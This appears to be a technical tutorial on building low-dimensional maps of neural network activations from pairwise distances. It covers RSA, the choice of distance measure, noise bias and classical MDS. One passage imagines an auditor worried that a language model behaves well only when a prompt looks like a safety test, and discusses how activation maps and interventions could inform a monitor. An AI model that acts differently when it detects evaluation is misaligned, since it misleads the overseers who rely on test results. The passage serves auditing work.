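# Low-dimensional maps of what neural networks represent: making them from pairwise distances, checking them and comparing them across networks

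## Representations, distances and maps

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last list is the network's output, for example a probability for every word that might come next in a sentence. Researchers usually call the lists in between, which the hidden layers produce, the network's internal representations. In a large language model, each of these lists has thousands of numbers, and nobody can read one directly. One way to get an overview is to feed the network a chosen set of inputs, measure how far apart the resulting lists are, and draw the inputs as points on a flat map, placing inputs closer together the more similar their lists are.

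### Activation vectors and the distances between them

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input at one position. The position matters for language models because they process text as a sequence of words and word fragments, and each layer produces a separate vector for each one. The *items* are the inputs or concepts on the map, such as the twelve months, forty emotions or a few thousand sentences.

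Studying an activation vector one coordinate at a time, for example by finding out what makes the 417th number go up, usually fails. Swapping two units in a hidden layer of a trained network, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves every output unchanged. Training starts from random numbers and doesn't favour any order of the units, so the 417th unit of one network has no particular relation to the 417th unit of another with the same design and training data. Parts of some networks allow more freedom. Where later layers use a vector only through weighted sums, rotating all the vectors together and building the opposite rotation into the weights also leaves every output unchanged. Rotation mixes the coordinates, so whatever the 417th one stood for is now spread over many.

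Neuroscientists have a similar problem with neurons. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the pattern of activity across a whole population of neurons, and not the single cell, as the thing that represents content. They picture the population as a space with one dimension per neuron, in which each pattern of activity is a point. The same picture works for a layer of an artificial network, with units in place of neurons. (Some individual units do respond to one recognisable thing, which is why the failure is only usual.)

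Distances between the points don't change under this swapping and rotating. Take a toy layer with two units and three items, whose activation vectors are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). A second network produces (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 3) for the same items. These are the first network's vectors rotated by ninety degrees, so the distances are the same even though the two networks look very different when compared unit by unit. In both, the first item is 3 away from the second and 5 away from the third, and the second is 4 away from the third. Stretching one axis would change the distances, though, and a network can often stretch an axis too without changing its output.

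For *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such distances, so twelve months give 66. These distances form a table called the *distance matrix*, which neuroscientists call a representational dissimilarity matrix. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

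Distances show more than whether a network distinguishes two items at all. The common way to test for a distinction is to train a small classifier on the activation vectors and see whether it can tell the items apart. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019), in *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*, point out that this test has a ceiling. If the classifier separates A from B perfectly, and C from D perfectly, both pairs score 100%, even if A and B lie much further apart than C and D. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give an example from brain scanning where classification and distances gave different results. Among the areas of visual cortex in one study, a classifier was most accurate at identifying the colour a person was looking at when it used activity from V1, the first stage. But the distances between the colours matched the way people perceive colour only in V4, a later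 stage.

### A map from a mileage table

Cities are the easiest example for seeing how a table of distances becomes a map. *The MDS Procedure*, a chapter in the manual of the statistics package SAS, uses an example from Kruskal and Wish (1978) based on the flying distances between ten American cities. Four of those cities are enough to show how it works.

Atlanta can go anywhere on a sheet of paper. The table contains no directions, so Chicago, which is 587 miles from Atlanta, can go anywhere on a circle of that radius around it. Denver is 1,212 miles from Atlanta and 920 from Chicago. Circles with those radii around the two cities cross at two points, one on each side of the line from Atlanta to Chicago, and either will do. Houston is 701 miles from Atlanta and 940 from Chicago, which also leaves two points, one about 885 miles from Denver and the other about 1,809. The table gives 879 miles,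 so Houston goes at the first. Every further city then has only one possible position.

The map has the right shape, but Atlanta's position and the direction of Chicago were arbitrary, so it has no north. The side on which Denver went was arbitrary too, so the map may be a mirror image of America, with Los Angeles on the right. More mileage data wouldn't fix either problem. In practice, a person can fix them using knowledge from outside the data. *Classical (Metric) Multidimensional Scaling*, a page in the documentation of R, another statistics package, runs the method on road distances between 21 European cities. Its example code then flips the vertical axis, with a comment explaining that this puts north at the top. The programmer had to know where north was, because the table of distances didn't contain that information.

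A *configuration* is a placement of the items as points whose mutual distances match the distance matrix. Shifting, rotating or reflecting it gives the same configuration, so "left", "up" and "clockwise" carry no information in a map of activation vectors. If happy emotions end up on the right and sad ones on the left, that may be a real contrast in the model, but the label "pleasantness" for the horizontal axis is a person's interpretation. Maps from two networks can also look quite different when one is just a mirror image of the other.

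The Houston calculation was also six miles out. Distances measured over the Earth's curved surface do not fit exactly on flat paper. The error is tiny for American cities but may be large for activation vectors, because the points can spread out in many more than two dimensions. R Documentation gives the general limit that *n* points at ordinary straight-line distances fit exactly in at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Twelve points, one for each month, could therefore need eleven dimensions, while a drawing has only two. Mistakes in a map of cities are also easier to notice, since anyone who has seen an atlas will see that something is wrong if Lisbon appears next to Warsaw. We have no such reference for what a network represents, so a bad map of it can look as convincing as a good one.

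### From colour judgements to artificial networks

The method for making such maps, *multidimensional scaling* (MDS), comes from psychology. Psychologists wanted to know how people arrange colours, sounds or faces in their minds. They had nothing like an activation vector, but they could collect judgements of how different two things seemed. In 1938 the American psychometrician Marion Richardson turned judgements of the similarity of colours into a two-dimensional arrangement. Only the abstract of his paper survives, but his problem prompted Young and Householder (1938), in *Discussion of a set of points in terms of their mutual distances*, to work out mathematically how to recover points from a complete table of distances.

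People can report that a red looks more like an orange than like a blue, but such comparisons contain errors and fix the distances only up to an unknown constant added to all of them. Torgerson (1952), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, gave a practical procedure for making a map from these judgements in three steps: build a scale of comparative distances, estimate the missing constant, and then find how many dimensions the distances need and where the points go. In the 1960s Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed versions that use only the rank order of the dissimilarities, meaning which pair is most alike, which comes next, and so on. Kruskal also supplied a measure of how badly a map fits, which he called stress.

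Shepard also gave the idea its philosophical justification. In 1970 he and Susan Chipman argued that one should look for a resemblance between the relations among things and the relations among their representations, rather than between a thing and its representation. A person's representation of a square need not be square, but if squares are more like rectangles than like circles, it should be more like the person's representation of a rectangle than like that of a circle. Shepard and Chipman called this a *second-order isomorphism*. We can use distance matrices to study representation because second-order isomorphism lets us compare systems made of completely different materials.

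To test a computational model of vision against a brain, neuroscientists would have to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron, or to which voxel (a small cube of tissue that a scanner measures as one value), and there is no obvious way to decide. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or a human's with a monkey's. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which avoids this matching. RSA computes a distance matrix for each system over the same stimuli and compares the matrices, for instance by correlating them. They tried it by relating scans of two visual areas to computational models of varying complexity.

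Laakso and Cottrell used distances to compare small artificial networks with each other in 2000, and Kriegeskorte (2015) lists them among the predecessors of RSA in *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*. When deep networks became good at recognising objects, neuroscientists applied RSA to them as they would to a brain area. In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016), Cichy and colleagues used 118 images to compute one distance matrix for each layer of a vision network, one for each brain region under study, and one for each millisecond of a recording of the brain's magnetic field. They could then compare the matrices to find which layer best matched which region, and at what moment.

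Researchers applied this approach to language models within a few years. Abdou and colleagues used 2,368 sentences from newspaper articles, for which the eye movements of ten readers had been recorded. They built a distance matrix for each layer of BERT, a language model with 24 layers, and measured how closely each sentence's distances to the other sentences matched between two layers. Readers tended to spend longer on sentences whose distances matched less closely. For two neighbouring layers in the middle of BERT, the correlation between this match and total reading time was −0.88. This is striking because BERT was not trained on reading behaviour, but it is hard to interpret. A standard score for grammatical complexity also correlated with reading time, at 0.66, so the sentences may be hard for both readers and the model, for reasons that a distance matrix can't separate.

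### What a map may be evidence for

Neuroscientists themselves are unsure what counts as evidence that something represents something else. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, cite a survey to that effect and try to sort the kinds of evidence out. For maps of artificial networks, three claims are worth keeping apart:

- The items are arranged this way in the model.
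- The model uses this arrangement to produce its output.
- Another network has the same arrangement.

The three need different evidence, and someone auditing an AI system would want them for different purposes. They are easy to confuse because the same picture can illustrate all three.

Suppose the auditor worries that a language model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a safety test. The auditor could collect some prompts that look like tests and some that look like ordinary use, and map the model's activations for them. If the two groups form separate clusters, the activations differ between them, which is worth knowing before trusting any test result. But the clusters don't show which difference between the prompts the activations reflect. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who looks for brain activity that tracks the ripeness of apples, using a variety in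 which ripe apples are red and unripe ones are green. Activity that tracks only colour will appear to track ripeness, unless the experimenter varies the two independently. Similarly, the auditor's test prompts may be longer or tidier than the ordinary ones, and the clusters might show only that the activations reflect length.

A map can separate test prompts cleanly from ordinary ones even if that separation has no effect on what the model does. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that picks up a signal by spillover from a neighbour. Its activity carries the information and may even correlate with the person's behaviour, yet nothing downstream relies on it. They argue that showing the information is used requires an intervention. Their example is a 1990 experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and monkeys'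 reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. The equivalent in an artificial network is to change the activations while the model runs and observe the output. The auditor needs this evidence before basing a monitor or a correction on the map. If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the clusters, a monitor that tracks them may miss a change in behaviour, and moving an activation vector from one cluster to the other won't change what the model does.

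Comparing networks matters because developers keep replacing their models. An auditor who has spent months establishing what one model's clusters mean would like to know whether those findings hold for its successor or whether further training has rearranged the clusters. RSA is best at comparing systems. Kriegeskorte and Kievit report that pictures of objects fall into strikingly similar arrangements in the visual cortex of humans and monkeys, which nobody could have found by pairing up neurons. Pohl and colleagues agree that comparison is perhaps RSA's most powerful application, but they treat it as a separate matter from whether a system represents a given feature. Two networks can have identical distance matrices at some layer even if only one of them uses the arrangement, so an auditor who has shown use in the old model still has to repeat the intervention in the new one.

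## Choosing the items, the activations and the distance

Before computing a map, a researcher must choose which items to include, which prompts to put them in, which of the network's activation vectors to use, and how to measure the distance between two vectors. Each choice can change the map and usually has more than one reasonable option, so it matters what each option leaves out.

### Items and prompts

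A map of three items can't show much, because three points always fit on a flat sheet, whatever the distances between them. Each further item adds distances that the map has to match, and for 360 pictures there are 64,620. Adding items takes little compute when the distances come from activations, because the network has to process each item only once per prompt, but ratings have to be collected for every pair.

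A wider range of items also differs in more ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues used 66 dimensions to account for 4.7 million judgements, covering 1,854 objects, about which of three objects was the odd one out. A flat map would lose most of that variation. Months differ in far fewer ways, so a flat map of them is more likely to keep the differences that matter.

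Ideally, the items differ in little besides the property under study. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent negation. They generated pairs of sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not". Subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's and averaging the differences over 150 pairs mostly cancels the sentences' other content and leaves the negation.

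Most items need surrounding text to make their meaning clear. "May" on its own, for example, could be a month or a verb. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) goes further and fills the prompt with example pairs of a description and the word it describes, before taking a vector for the concept of interest. The choice of examples might change that vector.

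Any single prompt leaves traces of its wording in the vector, so researchers often average the activations from many prompts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), for instance, averages the activations from prompts whose correct answer is Wednesday. Averaging removes the effects of wording that varies from prompt to prompt, but not of wording that all of an item's prompts share. The average can also fall where there are no real activations. If half the prompts for "May" use the month and half use the verb, the average falls between the two clusters of activations.

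### Layer and position

*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) makes a separate map for each layer of a language model and compares it with a map of human similarity judgements. As the title indicates, the human-like arrangement appears in some layers and then fades. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports that agreement with human judgements rises and falls across the layers differently in different models, so a simple rule such as "take the middle layer" will not find the arrangement in every model.

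If a researcher makes forty maps, one per layer, and publishes the one with the neatest circle, that circle will look neat partly by chance. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem. Using one set of English sentences, they tried layers between 10% and 55% of the way through each model and kept the layer and position where changing the activations most affected the model's translations. They then used that layer and position for the other languages and for held-out sentences.

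They considered two positions, the start of the negated verb and the end of the sentence, which is usually the full stop. The negation applies to the verb, which is a reason to use that position. But only the vector at the end can reflect the whole sentence, because these models compute each position's vector only from that position and the ones before it. At the verb in the French "ne taille pas", for example, the model has processed "ne" but not yet "pas".

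### What each distance ignores

In the table below, x and y are the activation vectors of two items, x·y is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x.

| Distance | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | ‖x − y‖, the square root of the summed squared differences | Any shift or rotation of all the vectors together |
| Cosine | 1 − x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | The lengths of the vectors |
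| Correlation | Cosine distance after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own coordinates | Length and overall level |
| Mahalanobis | √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)), where Σ records how coordinates vary together when the item stays the same | Much of the difference along directions that are noisy anyway |
| Cross-validated squared Euclidean | (x_A − y_A)·(x_B − y_B), where A and B are independent halves of the data | Differences that do not recur in both halves |
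| Classifier accuracy | Share of new vectors that a classifier assigns to the right one of two items | How far apart two items lie once the classifier separates them perfectly |
| Hellinger | ‖√p − √q‖ / √2, where p and q are the output probabilities for the two items | Anything in the activations that does not change these outputs |
| Rating | For example 9 − s, where s is the model's answer on a scale from 1 to 9 | Anything that does not affect the answer |

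Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which items are most alike. For the points A = (5, 0), B = (12, 5) and C = (3, 4), A and C are the closest pair by Euclidean distance but the farthest apart by cosine distance.

| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4.47 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 8.60 | 0.08 |
| B and C | 9.06 | 0.14 |

A and C are the closest pair by Euclidean distance but the furthest apart by cosine distance, because B is a long vector in nearly the same direction as A. Whether A and B should count as similar depends on what length means in the network. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, cite work showing that common words tend to have shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. Someone mapping meanings would probably want to ignore this difference in length, so cosine distance would suit them better. But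 if length reflects how intense an emotion is, cosine distance can't separate irritation from fury.

Correlation distance comes from brain research, where the overall level of a signal may mean little. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, notes that it discounts differences in mean activation. Correlation distance is harder to justify for a network layer whose activations can be rotated without changing the network's output, because the rotation changes the mean of each vector's coordinates and therefore the correlation distances.

 

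Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in noisy directions. It equals Euclidean distance after a rescaling that makes the noise equal and independent in every coordinate, as *Representational models* explains. A network usually returns the same vector each time it gets the same prompt, so the "noise" is the variation between different prompts for one item. Estimating the noise covariance Σ takes more prompts than coordinates, possibly thousands, unless you use a simplified estimate.

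As Abdou and colleagues pointed out, classifier accuracy has a ceiling. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* reached it when comparing brain activity for different fingers. The classifier was right close to 100% of the time, so the study switched to a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, which could still show which fingers' activity patterns were further apart. Classifiers trained on language model activations will often reach the same ceiling, since thousands of coordinates give them many ways to separate two items.

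Hellinger distance compares outputs instead of activations, so two items are close if they lead to similar probabilities for the next word. It uses the square roots of the probabilities, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A change from 1% to 4% counts almost five times as much as a change from 50% to 53%. The square roots also place every set of probabilities on a sphere of radius 1. As *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) notes, Hellinger distance is the Euclidean distance between these points, up to a constant factor, so the usual mapping methods work on it.

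Euclidean distance is measured in a straight line through the space even when the points lie on a curved surface, whereas geodesic distance is measured along the surface. There may be no single correct choice among these distances, so a pattern that appears under only one of them needs an argument for why that distance is appropriate.

### Vectors that all point the same way

Cosine distance is based on the angle between two vectors, measured at the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. It works poorly if all the vectors lie far from the origin in one direction. This often happens in language models, where unrelated pieces of text can have vectors in the same narrow cone. Researchers call this *anisotropy*.

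*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computes an average vector for each word or word fragment in GPT-2's vocabulary. In the last layer, the centre of these averages was 379 units from the origin, while a typical average was only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. Two words whose averages lie in unrelated directions from the centre would therefore still have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the ratio of these two distances was 0.6 to 0.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.7.

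The choice of vector can determine whether the items differ enough to map. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tests Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from word to word, on ten sentences about unrelated subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The final states had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all positions instead gave a mean of 0.453, with clear variation between pairs.

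Averaging over positions causes problems in other models, though. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities near 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs, because the vector at the first position was large enough to dominate the average. The researchers had to leave that position out. Longer texts can also look more alike, because averaging over more positions cancels more of the differences between positions and leaves the direction they share. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out that some languages need 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as English for the same sentence, and that several well-known comparisons across languages did not control for this.

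A single coordinate can have the same effect. Two vectors with a thousand coordinates, each randomly 1 or −1, have a cosine similarity close to zero. Adding one more coordinate, equal to 100 in both, raises the similarity to about 10,000/11,000, or 0.91. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves more generally that the similarity tends to 1 as the shared coordinate grows. Real values can be far larger than 100. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

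Such a coordinate leaves Euclidean distance unaffected only if its value is the same for every item. If a coordinate of 8,000 differs by 1% between two items, it adds 6,400 to their squared distance, while the thousand ordinary coordinates in the example together add about 2,000. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variation. A flat map of those layers may therefore show little besides those directions.

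The usual remedy for a shared direction is *mean-centring*, subtracting the average vector of all the items from each one before computing cosines. In the three-item example, this changes the cosine distances to 0.76 for A and C, 1.76 for A and B, and 1.81 for B and C, which puts the pairs in the same order as the Euclidean distances do. Centring has no effect on Euclidean distance itself. Models need different amounts of correction, so the amount has to be measured for each one. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

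Centring subtracts an average that depends on which items are in the set, so adding new items changes the cosine distances between the old ones. It can also make the result worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studied how a language model represents 169 demographic groups, such as combinations of age and political party. The researchers had reason to try centring because the median cosine distance between groups was only 0.10. Centring raised the correlation with survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 when they pooled all types of group. But it lowered the correlation from 0.455 to 0.375 among the age and party groups alone, and also lowered it within the other two types they tried. Centring had put the different types on a common scale without making the distances within any type more accurate, and the researchers decided against it.

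The shared directions may also be useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces the extreme coordinates in the last layer of many models to a simple tendency to predict common words, which the models override when the context calls for a rarer one. Removing such coordinates is reasonable when mapping the meanings of words, but in a study of what drives the model's output, it would discard part of the explanation.

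### Noise adds distance

Two prompts for the same item rarely give the same vector. This variation adds error to the measured difference between two items, and because distances square the differences, positive and negative errors don't cancel. As *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) notes, the measured distance is above zero even when the true distance is zero.

Suppose the noise in each coordinate has variance σ² and is independent between items. The difference between two items then has noise variance 2σ² in each coordinate, so over *d* coordinates the noise adds about 2*d*σ² to the squared distance. This increase varies a little from pair to pair, but proportionally less as the number of coordinates grows. For a thousand coordinates with Gaussian noise, the typical variation is about 4.5%. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions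 Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the increase in squared distance to show how irrelevant activity can hide a structure that two networks share.

The toy network with distances of 3, 4 and 5 shows how this affects a map. Its squared distances are 9, 16 and 25. Adding a thousand coordinates that contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 increases each squared distance by about 20, so the distances become 5.4, 6.0 and 6.7. The longest is now 25% longer than the shortest, down from 67%. If the standard deviation is 1, each squared distance grows by about 2,000 and the distances become roughly 44.8, 44.9 and 45.0. The noise then makes the squared distances vary by around 90 from pair to pair, much more than they originally differed, so chance determines even their order.

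If noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, their order survives, and an analysis that uses only ranks or correlations loses little. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) shows that this holds when the noise is independent and equal across measurements. Unequal noise adds structure from the experiment to the distance matrix (*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, 2021). Suppose a researcher averages 100 prompts for every month except May, which gets 10. With a thousand coordinates and a noise variance of 1, most squared distances grow by 20, but those involving May grow by 110. May ends up at the edge of the map only because it had fewer prompts. Noise that two items share pulls them together, so it is safest to use the same number of prompts, with the same wording, for every item.

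Cross-validation removes the error on average. The researcher splits the prompts into two independent halves, computes the difference between the items in each half, multiplies the two differences coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. Because the noise in the two halves is unrelated, its contribution averages to zero, leaving only the differences that recur. The result can be negative, unlike a true distance. It also has a higher variance than the ordinary estimate, by a factor of *M*/(*M* − 1) when the prompts are split into *M* parts. Two parts double the variance, while ten increase it by only 11%.

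Caplette and Lippé (2026) explain in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* that noise biases correlation distance by pulling correlations towards zero, and that no way of splitting the data removes this bias completely. Averaging many noisy correlations doesn't remove it either, so they recommend averaging the data before computing correlations. No form of cross-validation removes the effect of an irrelevant difference that recurs in every prompt, such as the number of letters in each month's name.

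### Asking the model for ratings

Psychologists made their maps from people's judgements, and researchers can do the same with a model by asking it how similar two things are. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method and the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 objection that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances obey. One rule is that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so it is worth asking the model about each pair in both orders.

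In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used ratings to map 360 photographs of rocks, twelve from each of 30 geological categories. They showed all 64,620 pairs to models that process both images and text, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and asked for a similarity rating from 1 to 9. For comparison, they measured Euclidean distances between the internal vectors that other networks, among them a CLIP image encoder and the image classifier ResNet-50, produced for the photographs. They then placed the rocks in eight dimensions using a form of MDS that depends only on rank order.

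An earlier study had produced an eight-dimensional map from people's ratings of the same rocks, with dimensions such as lightness, grain size and shininess. Sanders and colleagues aligned each model's map with this one using Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates, reflects and, in this case, stretches one map to match another as closely as possible. They then correlated the rocks' positions in the two maps along each dimension. They also tested how well each map predicted how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories, using a standard model in which a rock tends to go into the category whose known examples lie nearest.

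| Source of the map | Mean correlation with the human dimensions | Variation in human sorting explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o ratings (basic prompt) | 0.746 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout ratings | 0.722 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B ratings | 0.760 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B ratings | 0.690 | 74.4% |
| CLIP vectors | 0.651 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 vectors | 0.544 | 55.0% |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o's ratings predicted human sorting better than human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of the human ones, which is plausible because most pairs had received only one or two human ratings. The advantage nearly disappeared when they added five more rated dimensions and let the sorting model weight each dimension separately (92.7% for GPT-4o against 92.1% for people). Qwen's map matched the human dimensions best but predicted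 sorting worse than the human map, possibly because the alignment could stretch each dimension to fit, while the simpler sorting model had to use the dimensions at their existing scale.

The number of dimensions also mattered. GPT-4o's eight-dimensional map hardly captured the difference between red and green rocks, with a correlation of 0.32. With ten dimensions before alignment, the correlation rose to 0.80. Rewording the prompt mattered much less. GPT-4o had tended to give low ratings, and a prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale changed the ratings but barely changed their order, so the map stayed almost the same.

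Ratings did better than internal vectors in this study, but the vectors came from different networks than the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how a model's ratings relate to its own activations. Sanders and colleagues offer one reason to expect the two to differ. A model that gets two pictures at once can compare them directly, whereas two separately computed vectors are produced without that comparison. Ratings can also depend on the task. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier work in which the similarity structure recovered from language models changed from task to task, while people's stayed consistent.

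Two studies of language models found gaps between answers and activations, in opposite directions. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, the activations of even small models agreed well with human similarity judgements, but only the largest models gave answers that agreed equally well. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) looks at analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", in which the step between the first two words should match the step between the last two. How well an analogy fitted this pattern in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, predicted people's ratings of it, and the models' own analogies fitted the pattern well. The fit inside the models' activations predicted the ratings only about half as strongly in Gemma 3 27B, and less than a quarter as strongly in three other models. An auditor therefore can't substitute a map of ratings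 for a map of activations. Ratings are also answers, so a model that gives misleading answers can give misleading ratings too.

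## Computing a configuration from the distances

Placing items by drawing circles, as with the four American cities, works only if the distances fit together almost exactly. Distances between activation vectors contain noise, and an error in placing the second or third item would carry over to all the later ones. Researchers therefore use methods that place all the items at once. These methods differ mainly in what they are designed to match. Classical MDS matches inner products, other forms of MDS match the distances or just their order, and t-SNE and UMAP match only which items are neighbours.

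### Classical MDS

Suppose for a moment that we already know where the points are, and put the origin at their average position. Let bᵢⱼ be the inner product of the positions of items *i* and *j*. The table of all these inner products is the *Gram matrix*, B. Multiplying out the squared distance between two items gives

dᵢⱼ² = bᵢᵢ + bⱼⱼ − 2bᵢⱼ

The distance matrix gives the left-hand side. To solve for bᵢⱼ, we also need bᵢᵢ and bⱼⱼ, the squared distances of the two items from the origin, which the matrix doesn't contain.

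Taking averages removes them. With the origin at the average position, every row of B adds up to zero, so the mean of the squared distances in row *i* is bᵢᵢ + *t*, where *t* is the mean squared distance of the items from the origin. The mean of the whole table is 2*t*. Subtracting the means of rows *i* and *j* from dᵢⱼ² and adding back the overall mean leaves −2bᵢⱼ, so

bᵢⱼ = −½ (dᵢⱼ² − mean of row *i* − mean of row *j* + overall mean)

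This step is called *double-centring*. Textbooks write it as B = −½JD²J, where D² is the distance matrix with each entry squared and J is the matrix that subtracts the mean (1 − 1/*n* on the diagonal and −1/*n* everywhere else).

The remaining step turns inner products into coordinates. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. A symmetric table for *n* items has *n* eigenvectors at right angles to each other. We scale each eigenvector to length 1, then multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The entries of the resulting vector are the items' coordinates on one axis, in order. Across all *n* axes, the inner products between the new points are exactly those in B, so the distances between the points equal the original distances. A flat map keeps the two axes with the largest eigenvalues, along which the items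 spread out most.

Although we assumed we knew the points, the calculation used only their distances. Any set of points with the same distances and the same average has the same B, and two sets with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or a reflection. We had already fixed the shift by putting the origin at the average. The method therefore recovers everything about the configuration that the distances determine.

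The four seasons, placed in order at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, make an example small enough to work by hand. The straight-line distance is √2 between neighbouring seasons and 2 between opposite seasons. Counting steps around the year gives a different table of distances, with 1 between neighbouring seasons and 2 between opposite seasons.

| | Straight-line distances | Step counts |
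|---|---|---|
| Distance to a neighbour, to the opposite season | √2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Squared | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Mean of each row, and of the whole table | 2 | 1.5 |
| Entry of B for a season with itself, a neighbour, the opposite season | 1, 0, −1 | 0.75, 0.25, −1.25 |
| Eigenvalues of B | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, −1 |

For the straight-line distances, two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2 are (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2. Multiplying each by √2 gives (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). This recovers the circle, and no third dimension is needed because the other two eigenvalues are zero. Since the first two eigenvalues are equal, any rotated pair of eigenvectors would work equally well, so a different program might put spring somewhere else on the circle.

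### The same map from principal component analysis

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) computes this map from the activation vectors. It subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the items vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together.

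Let X be the table of centred activation vectors, with one row per item and one column per unit. The Gram matrix is XXᵀ and the covariance matrix is XᵀX/*n*. *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) gives a short proof that starts with an eigenvector *u* of the Gram matrix, so that XXᵀ*u* = λ*u*, and multiplies both sides by Xᵀ. This gives XᵀX(Xᵀ*u*) = λ(Xᵀ*u*), so Xᵀ*u* is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Every axis with a non-zero eigenvalue in one method therefore corresponds to an axis in the other, and the items have the same positions along both, apart from a possible flip.

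So if a paper shows a PCA plot and a classical MDS plot based on the same Euclidean distances, their agreement is not additional evidence for the map. One method can take much less computation than the other, though. For twelve months and a layer with 4,096 units, classical MDS uses a 12 by 12 Gram matrix, while PCA uses a 4,096 by 4,096 covariance matrix.

The link to PCA also makes the map easier to read. A PCA plot projects the points orthogonally onto a plane, which can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Two items are therefore at least as far apart in the network as they are on the map, and items that look close may be far apart along a direction the map leaves out.

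All this holds only for classical MDS with Euclidean distances. People often assume that MDS in general gives the same result as PCA, which *Generalized Biplots for Multidimensional Scaled Projections* (2017) attributes to confusing names, since "MDS" covers several methods. PCA also needs the vectors, whereas MDS can start from a table of similarity ratings or step counts, though the distances then may not fit any set of points.

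### Negative eigenvalues

The step counts give B an eigenvalue of −1, so the method would need the square root of −1 to place the seasons on that axis. This happens because no arrangement of points has these straight-line distances. Spring and autumn are 2 steps apart, and summer is 1 step from each, so summer has to lie exactly halfway along the straight line between them. So does winter. Two points have only one midpoint, however many dimensions the map has, so summer and winter would be in the same place when they should be 2 apart.

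A negative eigenvalue is a general sign of this. *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (de las Heras Santos, Falcó and Muñoz Almaraz, 2026) states the classical result, which goes back to Young and Householder and to Isaac Schoenberg, that a distance matrix fits some set of points in ordinary space if and only if B has no negative eigenvalues. The number of positive eigenvalues is then the number of dimensions the points need.

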